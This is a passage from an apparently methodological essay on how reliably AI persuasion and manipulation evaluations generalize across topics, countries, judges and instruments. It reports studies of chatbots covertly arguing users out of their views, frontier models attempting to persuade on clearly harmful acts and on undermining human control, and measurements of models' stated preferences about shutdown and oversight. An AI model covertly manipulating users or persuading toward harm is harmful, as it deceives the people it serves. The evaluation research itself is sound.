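0.18²/topics + 4(1.87²)/people

The table gives the square root of this, which is the standard error.

| Topics | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
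|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.184 |
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.068 |
| 25 | 0.124 | 0.052 |
| 50 | 0.121 | 0.045 |
| Unlimited | 0.118 | 0.037 |

An experiment with 1,000 people spread over 10 topics gives a better estimate than one with 10,000 people on a single topic. The number of topics worth including depends on the sample size. With 1,000 people, 10 topics bring most of the possible gain, and going from 10 to 50 cuts the standard error by only 8%. With 10,000 people, the same increase cuts it by a third.

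The two terms in the formula are equal when there are about 430 people per topic, which means two or three topics for a study of 1,000 people and 23 for a study of 10,000. With fewer topics, the choice of topic is the larger source of error.

### Topic sampling and the party-cue experiment

The party-cue values come from Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, who proposed a design with three steps.

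1. List the population of topics. For American policy, they searched an archive of opinion polls from 2016 for questions that asked whether people supported a policy, and treated differently worded questions about the same policy as one.
2. Draw topics from the list at random. They drew 48.
3. Run the same experiment on every topic and analyse the results together with a hierarchical model.

In the conference talk *Topic Sampling @ SPSA 2024*, Rainey and Clifford (2024) give an example in which the treatment was a sentence about the parties. Before answering a question about importing drugs from Canada, people read that Republicans are more likely to favour this and Democrats more likely to oppose it. Clifford and colleagues found that the effect of such cues varied considerably from policy to policy, and that they could partly predict this variation.

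A hierarchical model gives each topic j its own baseline α_j and its own effect δ_j, and assumes that the effects follow a normal distribution:

y_ij = α_j + δ_j T_i + ε_ij, with δ_j ~ N(μ_δ, σ_δ²)

Here y_ij is person i's answer on topic j, and T_i is 1 for people in the treatment group and 0 for everyone else. μ_δ is the mean effect across topics, and σ_δ is the standard deviation of the effect between topics, the same quantity as σ_ψ above. The model pulls each topic's estimate towards the mean, pulling the noisiest furthest, which keeps a chance result on one topic from looking like a real difference.

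Clifford and Rainey (2023), in *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*, also describe a simpler estimator of the typical effect that does not assume a normal distribution. They recommend publishing the effect for each topic, the standard deviation of the effects across topics, and perhaps how the effects depend on features of the topics. This information is missing from the British experiments with 707 political topics.

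In the 2024 talk, Rainey and Clifford checked the hierarchical model on four sets of topics whose true effects they knew. The intervals for the typical effect contained the true value in all four sets. The model estimated a standard deviation of 0.04 across topics both when the true value was 0.05 and when every topic had the same effect. Its estimates can therefore show that effects differ a lot or very little across topics, but not that they are identical.

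They advise researchers to use about 25 to 50 topics and to recruit 20% to 50% more people than for a single-topic study. The formula above helps explain this advice. To reach the standard error of 0.118 that a 1,000-person study of one topic reports, a researcher would need about 1,300 people with ten topics or 1,100 with 25. With one or two topics, no number of people would be enough, because the error from the choice of topics alone is larger than 0.118.

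With 25 topics, we can also measure how much topics differ. Even with unlimited participants, the 95% interval for the standard deviation across topics runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate with ten topics, and from about 0.8 to 1.4 times with 25.

A random sample of topics goes out of date. Of the 48 policies, 40% were still in the archive's polls three years later. Clifford and colleagues regard this as considerable stability, but pollsters had stopped asking about the other 60%.

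Another experiment found similar variation between topics. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, tested party cues on 34 American policy issues and estimated that the variation between issues is plausibly one-third to two-thirds the size of the variation between published studies. A good part of the disagreement in that literature could therefore come from researchers having picked different issues. Clifford and Rainey note that Tappin's standard deviation between issues also comes to 0.18 on a seven-point scale. They converted it from a rounded figure of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the unrounded estimate could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.21, and the match is less exact than it looks.

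### The case that persuasive effects hardly vary

If effects were nearly the same everywhere, the results of a single-topic study would mostly generalize. The best evidence that they are comes from political advertising. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments with 49 real advertisements and 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign, reported in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. Earlier studies had differed in their participants, questions and analysis as well as their messages, so nobody could tell which of these explained the differences in results. Coppock and colleagues kept the sampling, questions and analysis the same from March to November.

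On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.07 between experiments. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. The effect varied little with who had paid for the advertisement, which party the viewer supported or whether the viewer lived in a closely fought state. An advertisement shown in several different weeks worked about equally well each time. Statistical tests could not rule out that all the advertisements had the same effect.

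Coppock and colleagues also suggest why other researchers might believe that persuasion depends heavily on circumstances. If journals had published only the significant results on candidates' favourability, readers would have seen four of the 59, one large positive effect and three negative ones. Theorists would then have tried to explain the differences by the advertisements' content or timing, even though the differences were mostly noise.

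In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed a much larger dataset of 146 experiments that the company Swayable ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had the complete archive, so selective publication can't have distorted the results. Coppock is an author of both papers. The table gives effects on voting intentions in percentage points.

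| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation between advertisements | Standard deviation divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, congressional and other races | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| 2020, congressional and other races | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 2020, presidential race | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.38 |

These differences are tiny in absolute terms, and an evaluator who could count on a standard deviation of 1.5 points or less would not have to worry much about the choice of topic. But they are large compared with the average effect. Hewitt and colleagues point out that an advertisement is often 50% more or less persuasive than average, enough to matter in a close election. They also found that the usual theories, such as those about negative tone or emotional appeals, did not reliably predict which advertisements would do best, and that a feature that helped in 2018 often made no difference in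 2020.

The 2016 study is weaker evidence for uniform effects than its title suggests. The margin of error on its average implies that a typical experiment measured favourability with a standard error of about 0.14, nearly three times the average effect and twice the estimated standard deviation between experiments. That much noise makes real differences between experiments hard to detect. The two tests for such differences gave p-values of 0.09 and 0.07, which are not strong evidence that there are none.

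These studies mostly varied the message rather than the topic. Thirty of the 2016 advertisements attacked Donald Trump, and most of the others were about Hillary Clinton, so people heard different arguments about the same two candidates, whom they already knew well. The nearest equivalent in an AI evaluation is giving a model different prompts on one topic. The party-cue experiments kept the form of the message and changed the policy, and they found considerable variation. Both findings can be true if people's views are easier to change on some subjects than on others.

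### From short advertisements to long conversations

Conversations with AI models have much larger effects than these advertisements, often around 10 points or more on a 100-point scale. The back-and-forth explains only part of the difference. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message alone moved people by about 7 points, several times as much as the average campaign advertisement. The topic is probably a large part of the reason, since most people have firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a policy question from a pollster's list.

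For an evaluation, it matters whether the differences between topics grow along with the effects. In Hewitt and colleagues' data, the standard deviation rose faster than the average, though this comes from only three groups of elections. If a model moves people by 10 points on average, the standard deviation between topics would be about 5 points if it stays at about half the average effect, but 1.5 points or less if it stays at the absolute level found for the advertisements.

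The few direct comparisons between videos and conversations don't settle whether the gap between topics grows with the size of the effect. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the gap between immigration and the minimum wage was 6.7 points for the models. For the campaign videos, it was 7.6 points with the reweighted minimum wage estimate and 3.8 with the original one. Because the models were considerably more persuasive than the videos, the 7.6-point gap suggests no growth with effect size, while the 3.8-point gap fits proportional growth quite well.

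The earlier American experiment with three topics is a little more informative. Its videos and its chatbot each had an average effect of about 13 points. After removing sampling error, the standard deviation between topics was about 5 points for the videos and 7 for the chatbot. So the effects of even short videos can vary a great deal from one policy to another, and the small differences between candidate advertisements are a poor guide to that variation.

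Conversation could make a model's persuasive effect vary either less or more across topics. A model can respond to each person's objections and drop an argument that isn't working, which might help most on difficult topics and so even out the results. But models persuade largely by supplying information, and some topics offer many more facts that people haven't already heard, which could widen the differences.

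The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the best evidence that effects are similar across topics. They describe the effects on behaviour in their first study as fairly consistent across eight petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. But with about a thousand responses per petition, differences of a few points would be hard to detect. In the second study, the results also held when the researchers left out one petition at a time, but this is a weak test of whether petitions differ, because removing a petition whose effect was 10 points above the average of the eight would lower that average by only 1.4 points.

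If people's ratings are as noisy as in the British experiments, a single-topic AI experiment on 1,000 people has a reported standard error of 1 point. The next table shows how often the experiment's 95% interval would contain the model's typical effect, and how much spreading the same people over 25 topics would help.

| Standard deviation between topics | Coverage with one topic | True standard error, one topic | True standard error, 25 topics |
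|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 94% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 points | 73% | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 points | 30% | 5.1 | 1.4 |

The first two rows use the smallest and largest values from the advertising archive, and the last assumes a standard deviation of 5 points, half the average effect of 10 points. The evidence on policy topics is closer to the last row, but each study covers just two or three topics. Using 25 topics removes most of the error if the advertising figures are wrong, and it does not reduce precision if they are right.

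This problem affects comparisons between models less when the models argue about the same topics, because the choice of topics then adds error only through the model-topic interaction, σ²(mt). The political science studies do not estimate that interaction because they did not test several competing persuaders on the same topics.

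## Elections in three countries and covert persuasion over eight weeks

In most persuasion experiments, the participants all live in one country and have signed up for a conversation meant to change their minds. Sampling more topics changes neither condition. Two studies vary these conditions, but both also change several other things at the same time.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. In the election experiments, people rated their preference between two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a model argued for one of them. The table gives the gap between people whose model argued for one side and those whose model argued for the other.

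| Vote | People in the experiment | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president: Harris or Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian federal election: Carney or Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish president: Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Massachusetts measure, people without extreme views | 193 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

The Canadian and Polish gaps come from the 766 people in Canada and 523 in Poland whose model had the standard instruction to argue from facts. All four gaps are about twice the size of an ordinary persuasion score because the two groups moved in opposite directions. In Canada, each group moved about 5 points from where it started.

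### Country or election?

The Massachusetts result makes it doubtful that Canadians and Poles are more than three times as easy to persuade as Americans, as the table might suggest. The two American gaps differ by about 20 points, nearly three times the difference between the US presidential and Canadian gaps. The 193 people in the Massachusetts row started without extreme views, which helps explain their large gap. But the models also moved 99 strong opponents of the measure by 14.8 points and 209 strong supporters by 5.6, compared with control groups. In the presidential experiment, the movement in each direction was about 1.4 points.

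Americans' opinions of the presidential candidates were probably more settled. Donald Trump was running for the third time, while Mark Carney and Karol Nawrocki were new to electoral politics. In the US, the first ratings and the experimental conditions together explain 94% of the variation in the second ratings, compared with 79% in Canada and Poland. This is only indirect evidence, because the percentage is also higher when people's first ratings are further apart, as the Americans' were. But after allowing for the first ratings, Americans' second ratings varied by about 10 points, compared with 18 or 19 in the other two countries.

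The conversations also differed between countries. Some American participants discussed the candidates' personalities and others discussed their policies, which changed the gap by nearly 2 points. Canadians and Poles discussed a policy issue they had picked themselves. The prompt made a larger difference. When Lin and colleagues told the model not to use facts, the gap fell to about 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland, which is below the American figure. Changing one instruction in Poland therefore had about as much effect as running the experiment in the US instead of Poland.

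A country's electoral system can also affect the score. Poland elects its president in two rounds, and participants said how they would vote in each. In the same conversations, the model arguing for Nawrocki raised his first-round support by 6.3 percentage points and his support in a run-off against Trzaskowski by 13.3.

Canada and Poland shared two model families, which allows a rough check on whether changing the country changes their order. The gap for the GPT model was 11.0 points in Canada and 7.6 in Poland, while for the DeepSeek model it was 10.6 and 11.3. The order reverses, but the swing of 4.1 points has a standard error of about 4.6, so there may be no interaction between model and country, or one as large as the differences between leading models.

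### A design that separates country from election

Each election belongs to one country, so elections are nested within countries. If c stands for country, e for election and n_e for the number of elections tested per country, the variance between the country averages is:

σ²(c) + σ²(e:c)/n_e + sampling error

Because the data cover only one election per country, they can't separate differences between countries from differences between elections within a country. After removing sampling error, the three election gaps have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, which could come entirely from either source or from a mix of both. Google DeepMind's comparison of India, the UK and the US on public policy has the same problem, because most of the topics changed with the country.

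Testing several votes in each country, such as a national election, a regional one and a referendum, would let researchers estimate the two terms separately. An even cleaner design would replace candidates with policy questions that make sense everywhere, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. Every country would get the same models and prompts, and a computer would assign the questions instead of participants choosing them. Asking every question in every country would let researchers separate an average difference between countries from a difference on particular questions.

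Even this design couldn't separate the effect of language from the effect of country. Running the Canadian part in both English and French would help, although the two groups of speakers differ in other ways. Researchers should also record how firmly people hold their initial opinions. If the countries no longer differ once the analysis compares people with equally firm opinions, the original difference probably came from how settled the question was in each country. Three countries would also be too few to estimate the standard deviation across countries well, for the same reason that three domains were too few.

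### One point or twenty-one

Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people don't know. They had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey.

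Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36, about ten times as large.

This 20-point gap is about three times the 6.7-point gap between immigration and the minimum wage in the first study by Chen and colleagues, and only slightly larger than the 18-point gap between arguing for and against in-state tuition in their second. The setting can therefore matter at least as much as any difference researchers have found by changing the topic. But much else changed along with secrecy, so the gap does not isolate its effect.

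| Feature | Covert persuasion | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the subject | The model, if an opening came up | The researchers |
| Instruction | Mention it in passing, at most once per relevant conversation | Challenge the participant's position |
| Typical length of the material on basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| People reached | 60% | Everyone assigned to it who had the survey chat |
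| Time until measurement | Anything up to eight weeks | None |
| Chatbot | An assistant that people had used for weeks | One built into a survey |

The published results allow a rough breakdown of the tenfold difference. Being assigned to covert persuasion raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was 0.068 standard deviations, about twice the effect of assignment. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimate was 0.14. Velez and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't causal, because people's own behaviour determined who was in that group. Limited reach and the delay before measurement might each account for a factor of about two, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for secrecy, length, the wording of the instruction and the type of chatbot combined.

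More repetition does not seem to have made the persuasion more effective. Participants whose earlier chats suggested many openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but they were no more persuaded.

A side experiment on the same platform suggests that persuasion with a hidden aim need not be weak. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The topic and comparison group were different, so this doesn't measure the effect of secrecy, but it does suggest that getting people to discuss the subject at length matters a great deal.

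The effect also varied with how participants were recruited. In open conversations about basic income with people from Prolific, it was 0.56 standard deviations for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.36 among the voters in the main experiment. Both experiments covered the same topic and used a chat about something unrelated as the control. Some of the difference may come from the models or the spread of opinion in each sample, but a score from Prolific may not hold for voters recruited in other ways.

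An evaluator should treat the setting as a fixed facet and report separate scores for covert and open persuasion if a claim covers both.

The two scores may also need different samples of topics. Topics differ in how easily people change their minds about them, and for covert persuasion they also differ in how often they come up. Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because conversations offered many openings to raise it, so their covert result is more likely to be too high than too low for other topics.

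Which side is easier to argue may also depend on whether the persuasion is open or covert. The chatbot moved supporters of basic income more than opponents when it argued openly (0.42 against 0.22), but moved opponents more than supporters when it argued covertly (0.057 against 0.022), perhaps because arguments in favour were easier for the model to slip into a conversation. The covert figures are too small and noisy to establish the reversal.

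### Which participants are easier to persuade?

If a few characteristics predicted who is persuadable, researchers could use them to adjust a score from one population to apply to another. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested six: trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, interest in politics, breadth of news sources, and whether the model argued against the participant's own party. Their 1,523 American participants considered gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, and on most topics chatted with a model for three minutes before answering. Some models were instructed to argue one side, while others discussed the topic naturally.

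Aldahoul and colleagues tested each characteristic three times: on all conversations, on those with the instruction and on those without it. Only one of the 18 tests was significant after correction, and it used all the conversations. It showed that people moved less when the model argued against their own party. This contradicts both the researchers' prediction and their pilot study, and they present it as a result to replicate.

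Such findings are unstable. Trust in AI, for example, was the most important characteristic in an exploratory analysis of the Canadian election experiment by Lin and colleagues, but age came first in Poland. Aldahoul and colleagues found no effect of trust. Velez and colleagues found a larger covert effect among people who trusted their platform (0.060 versus 0.021), but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In the British experiments, only 2 of 14 characteristics reliably changed AI's advantage over human persuaders.

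These results mean there is no reliable formula yet for converting an American score into a Polish one. They don't show that everyone is equally persuadable, because detecting a difference between groups takes far more participants than detecting an average effect.

Telling the model to argue a side mattered much more than any of the six characteristics. It added 10.6 percentage points to the model's influence, while models without the instruction had no detectable influence. The odds ratios for the four topics ranged from 1.23 for policing to 1.68 for taxes, but sampling error alone would produce that much variation.

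### Why the variance between studies can't fill the gap

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so it could in principle provide the variance components that single experiments lack. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The pooled difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.09), so the two were about equally persuasive. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that newer models were more persuasive than even expert humans.

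About 76% of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences rather than sampling error. This share and the width of the pooled interval imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 between the true effects. A new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from a human advantage of 0.2 to an AI advantage of 0.25.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the conversation design (a single message or an exchange) and the domain explained this variation. None was significant alone, but together they explained 82% of the variation between studies. The share of the remaining variation that reflected real differences fell to 36%.

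The 82% is much less impressive than it sounds because the regression has six coefficients and only seven studies, each with a different combination of model, design and domain. Six coefficients will fit almost any seven results closely, and Hölbling and colleagues warn of overfitting.

The combinations also overlap too little to separate the causes. All the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 studies used single messages, and all the Claude studies used exchanges. GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its exchanges were about politics and its single messages were about health. The estimated advantage of exchanges therefore depends on using the older models' results to adjust for the difference between health and politics. In the combined analysis, the GPT-3 models also appear more persuasive than GPT-4. This could be a real effect, but confounding is more likely.

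Variance between studies mixes facets in this way because research teams choose their own topics, models, prompts, participants, control groups and outcomes. In this meta-analysis, the human persuasion that AI was compared with also varied, from individuals with a financial incentive to campaign videos. If teams that use newer models also tend to use longer conversations, the two effects add up or cancel out, and we can't tell which from the total.

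The total also depends on how broad each study is. Suppose that topics are the only source of variation and have a standard deviation of 5 points, so the variance component for topics is 25. The variance between studies would be 25 if each study used one topic, but only 1 if each used 25 topics. An evaluator who entered 1 as the topic component in a D study would wrongly conclude that a single topic is nearly enough.

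## Variation from prompts, judges and instruments in automated evaluations

Automated evaluations make it much easier to separate the effects of different facets, because a computer can run every model with every topic, prompt and judge. Several researchers have used this to carry out full G studies. The G studies below cover safety labels, the quality of chatbot answers and models' stated preferences. None measures manipulation of people, so an evaluator shouldn't copy their variance components into a D study of manipulation. But most propensity scores come from the same kind of automated process, and these studies show where its errors can arise.

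### Judges and their instructions

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely to requests involving hazards such as self-harm and violent crime. Three AI judges labelled 141 responses from four models as safe or unsafe. Each judge labelled every response eight times for each combination of five versions of the judging prompt and three temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), which produced 50,760 labels. The score was the overall percentage of safe responses.

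The table gives each source's share of the error variance in that score. The last column estimates what each source would contribute, in the same units, with only one judge and one prompt. For example, averaging over three judges divided the judge term by 3, so using one judge multiplies it by 3.

| Source | Share with 3 judges and 5 prompts | Multiply by | With 1 judge and 1 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
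| How strict the judges are overall | 43.8 | 3 | 131 |
| Differences between responses to the same type of hazard | 20.8 | 1 | 21 |
| Judge-response interaction | 16.7 | 3 | 50 |
| Prompt-judge interaction | 12.4 | 15 | 186 |
| Differences between types of hazard | 4.9 | 1 | 5 |
| Prompt wording overall | under 0.5 | 5 | under 3 |

In the full design, the judges were the largest source of error. Some were stricter than others, and they also disagreed about particular responses, mostly the 6% that were not clearly safe.

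The figure of under 0.5% for prompt wording is an average over the three judges, so it can understate how much wording matters. If a new wording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, the average hardly moves, and the effect appears in the prompt-judge interaction instead. With only one judge and one prompt, these shifts can't cancel out. The prompt-judge interaction is then the largest source of error, and the total error variance is about four times as large as in the full design. This estimate is consistent with Messing's own projections, in which using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each halves the standard error.

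Even with the interaction included, the result is a lower bound on how much prompts can matter, because all five prompts gave the judges the same task and none changed the instructions to the models under test. Kishore also defines the prompt facet narrowly, as different wordings of the same rubric and scale. In a manipulation evaluation, the models under test are also instructed to supply facts, persuade by any means or use manipulative tactics. Changing this instruction moved GPT-5 from first place to last in Chen and colleagues' experiments on people.

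One faulty prompt can also change the whole breakdown of error variance. Messing tested five prompts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and one left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many of the answers to that prompt ran until they hit the length limit. Messing excluded the prompt, but including it and counting the unfinished answers as wrong would have raised the share of error variance related to prompts to 70%.

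The exact shares for the safety benchmark are also uncertain. When Messing repeated the analysis on a log-odds scale, which stretches out differences between rare outcomes, the share from the judges' overall strictness rose to 70.7% and the share from the judge-response interaction fell to 4.3%. The judges are the largest source of variation on both scales, but three judges are too few to estimate how much AI judges differ in general.

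Collecting more transcripts does not fix the problem. Messing also used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With one judge, one prompt and 100 matches, the 95% confidence interval contained the average over all judges and prompts about as often as it should. With 2,000 matches, it did so only 78% of the time. Clifford and Rainey found the same error in experiments that relied on a single topic rather than a single judge.

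### When judges favour different models

A strict judge lowers every model's score without changing their ranking, but the ranking could change if one judge favours Claude and another favours Gemini. Messing's analysis does not estimate this model-judge interaction because it treats the four models' responses as one pool of items.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated it from 350,000 judgments of chatbot answers. The study compared 42 systems, made by combining 14 models with three prompt setups. Up to nine AI judges rated each answer from 0 to 5. If m stands for the system and j for the judge, adding questions while keeping one judge brings the generalizability coefficient towards a ceiling:

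Ceiling with one judge = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mj)]

On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, the coefficient's ceiling was 0.60 when Anand drew the judge from all nine and 0.80 when the judge came from six current models. The other three judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. To reach a coefficient of 0.80 with 30 questions, an evaluator would need 25 judges like the full nine or 5 like the six current models.

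The result also depends on the questions. On the other three question sets, the six current judges had ceilings between 0.83 and 0.93, so one good judge could be enough to rank those systems. But the systems ranged from 2024 models to the latest ones, which makes ranking easier. Among ten current leading models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance on three of the four sets.

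A panel of judges can also be less varied than it looks. In a test with five open-weight judges, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Using three versions of one company's model as judges therefore gives an evaluator fewer than three independent judgments.

Better instructions can reduce the number of judges an evaluation needs. When Anand replaced the general 0-to-5 rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, a ten-point scale and some reference answers, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3 on the same questions. Giving judges clear and borderline examples of guilt appeals or false urgency might have a similar effect in a manipulation evaluation, but this needs testing.

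Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. Kishore notes that a G study provides evidence only about generalization, which is one part of the case for a score's validity. If every AI judge mistakes polite flattery for warmth, adding judges makes the score more consistent but doesn't correct the mistake.

Disagreement among AI judges is still a useful warning that their labels may be wrong. In another of Messing's tests, AI judges decided which country a response favoured, and a majority vote of nine people served as the correct answer. The AI judges were right on all the responses where their labels varied least, but on only 55% of those where they varied most. The test had only 50 responses, but it suggests that a propensity evaluation could sensibly assign human reviewers to the transcripts on which the AI judges disagree.

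### Rating scales and pairwise comparisons

An evaluator can ask a judge to rate each transcript or to pick the more manipulative of two. Messing compared these formats on political texts, with the same three judges rating each text's ideology from 1 to 5 in one version and choosing between two texts in the other.

| Source | Share of error variance, ratings | Share of error variance, pairwise |
|---|---|---|
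| How the judges differ overall | 54.4% | 68.4% |
| Texts within the same category | 26.9% | 7.6% |
| Prompt-judge interaction | 9.3% | 0.1% |
| Prompt wording overall | 8.1% | 0.4% |
| Order in which the judge saw the texts | – | 20.9% |

Judges differ in where they draw the line between a 3 and a 4, and some give nearly everything a middle rating. In a pairwise comparison, the judge applies one standard to both texts, so much of this error cancels. That probably explains why the wording of the prompt mattered less in the pairwise version.

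Pairwise comparisons introduce an error that ratings don't have, because judges may favour whichever text they see first or last. In an early version of Messing's test, one judge picked the second text 91% of the time. Forced choices also produce noise when the texts are alike. A judge allowed to declare ties did so for 85% of the pairs, but the judges in the main test had to choose one text every time.

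Anand found a similar trade-off. Pairwise judging raised the ceiling for one judge to 0.986, although the estimate comes from only 11 systems. However, the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. Showing every pair in both orders removes most of this bias from the average.

Pairwise judgments can show which of two models is more manipulative, but not how often either one manipulates, because the judge has to pick one transcript as more manipulative even when both are very mild. A score that will be compared with a threshold needs ratings or yes-or-no labels, and differences between judges distort those more than they distort pairwise judgments.

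### Five ways to measure the same preference

Changing the judge or rewording a prompt leaves most of the test intact. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, changed the whole method of measurement, or instrument. The study asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, human oversight and losing its memory between conversations. It used five instruments, five times each:

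- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a game in which the model collects points until the attached cost, described in numbers, becomes too high
- the same kind of game with the cost described in words
- a request for the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another
- a request that the model predict its own choice

Hung measured whether a model puts the 15 outcomes in the same order whichever instrument is used. The part of a model's ordering that holds across instruments had a variance component of 0.0279. The part that changes with the instrument had a component of 0.1963, and variation between repeats had 0.3279. With five instruments and five repeats of each, the generalizability coefficient is:

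0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.0279 / 0.0803 ≈ 0.35

Hung reports 0.348. With a single instrument used once, which is closer to common practice, it falls to 0.051.

The same components give the number of instruments needed for a coefficient of 0.80. At that level, the error variance has to be a quarter of the 0.0279, or about 0.0070. With five repeats, each instrument contributes 0.1963 + 0.3279/5 = 0.2619, which the design divides by the number of instruments:

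0.2619 / 0.0070 ≈ 37.5

So a study would need about 38 instruments. Doubling the instruments raises the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.516, while doubling the repeats to ten raises it only to 0.378.

The figure of 38 instruments is very rough. A standard 95% interval, calculated from Hung's variance components and their degrees of freedom, runs from about 15 to several hundred. The broader finding that instruments matter is much better supported. About 88% of the variance that distinguished one model's ordering from another's changed with the instrument. When Hung ran the same calculation on 200 simulated datasets with no instrument effect, that share never exceeded 44%.

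The five instruments also weren't all independent. Forced choices and predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.99, and the two points games had a correlation of 0.86, but the correlations between forced choices and the games were only 0.01 and −0.29. A researcher who used only forced choices and predictions would have seen near-perfect agreement and learned almost nothing about whether the result holds for other methods.

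Hung tested eight models, but the coefficient comes from only five because the analysis needed a score in every cell, and Claude, Hermes and Llama gave too many unusable answers. Claude refused 18.4% of the requests and gave a trade-off rate of exactly zero in every usable answer. Hermes often ran into the length limit, and only 37.1% of its answers were usable. The results therefore describe models that readily answer such questions and may not hold for models that tend to refuse.

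A propensity evaluation should count a refusal to manipulate someone as no attempt. It should treat a reply that breaks off halfway as missing data, because an attempt might have followed. Dropping every model with many refusals would remove the best-behaved models from the comparison.

Hung's coefficient also measures something narrower than most readers of a propensity score would want to know. The analysis put every model's scores on a common scale, which removed any overall difference between models. An equivalent coefficient for manipulation would measure whether a model that relies more on guilt than on false urgency in one test does the same in another. It would not measure whether one model manipulates more than another overall, and the coefficient for that comparison could be higher or lower.

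Still, propensity evaluations differ from one another at least as much as Hung's instruments do. One counts eight manipulative techniques in political conversations, another records whether a model agrees to persuade at all, and others place the model in a simulated negotiation. Zaman and colleagues found that model rankings barely agreed across six such environments. Evaluators have little reason to assume that these methods measure the same tendency until someone runs several of them on the same models.

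### Willingness to persuade, by topic and version

The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval tests whether one AI model will try to persuade another that plays the user. Its results show how much a propensity score can depend on the topics and the exact model version. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) divides the eval's 600 topics into six categories: facts, harmless opinions, controversial opinions, conspiracy theories, statements that undermine human control, and clearly harmful acts such as kidnapping.

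All the models tried to persuade people on harmless topics, and most did so on conspiracy theories. They differed mainly on clearly harmful acts. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of the time, depending on the type of harm, while Claude 4 Opus still tried to persuade people in around 30% of cases. A test with only harmless topics would have shown no difference between models, however many topics it included.

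Averaging over all the categories would also hide most of the difference. Suppose there are six equally large categories, and two models comply with every request in five of them. In the sixth, which covers harmful acts, one model complies with every request and the other refuses them all. Their overall scores would be 100% and 83%. An evaluator should treat category as a fixed facet and report a score for each category.

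Six months later, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in an update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. The table gives the share of clearly harmful topics on which each model attempted to persuade.

| Model | Condition | Attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Earlier comparison | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Low reasoning setting | About 90% |
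| Gemini 3 Pro | High reasoning setting | About 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two sentences removed from the prompt | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Low or high reasoning setting | About 0% |

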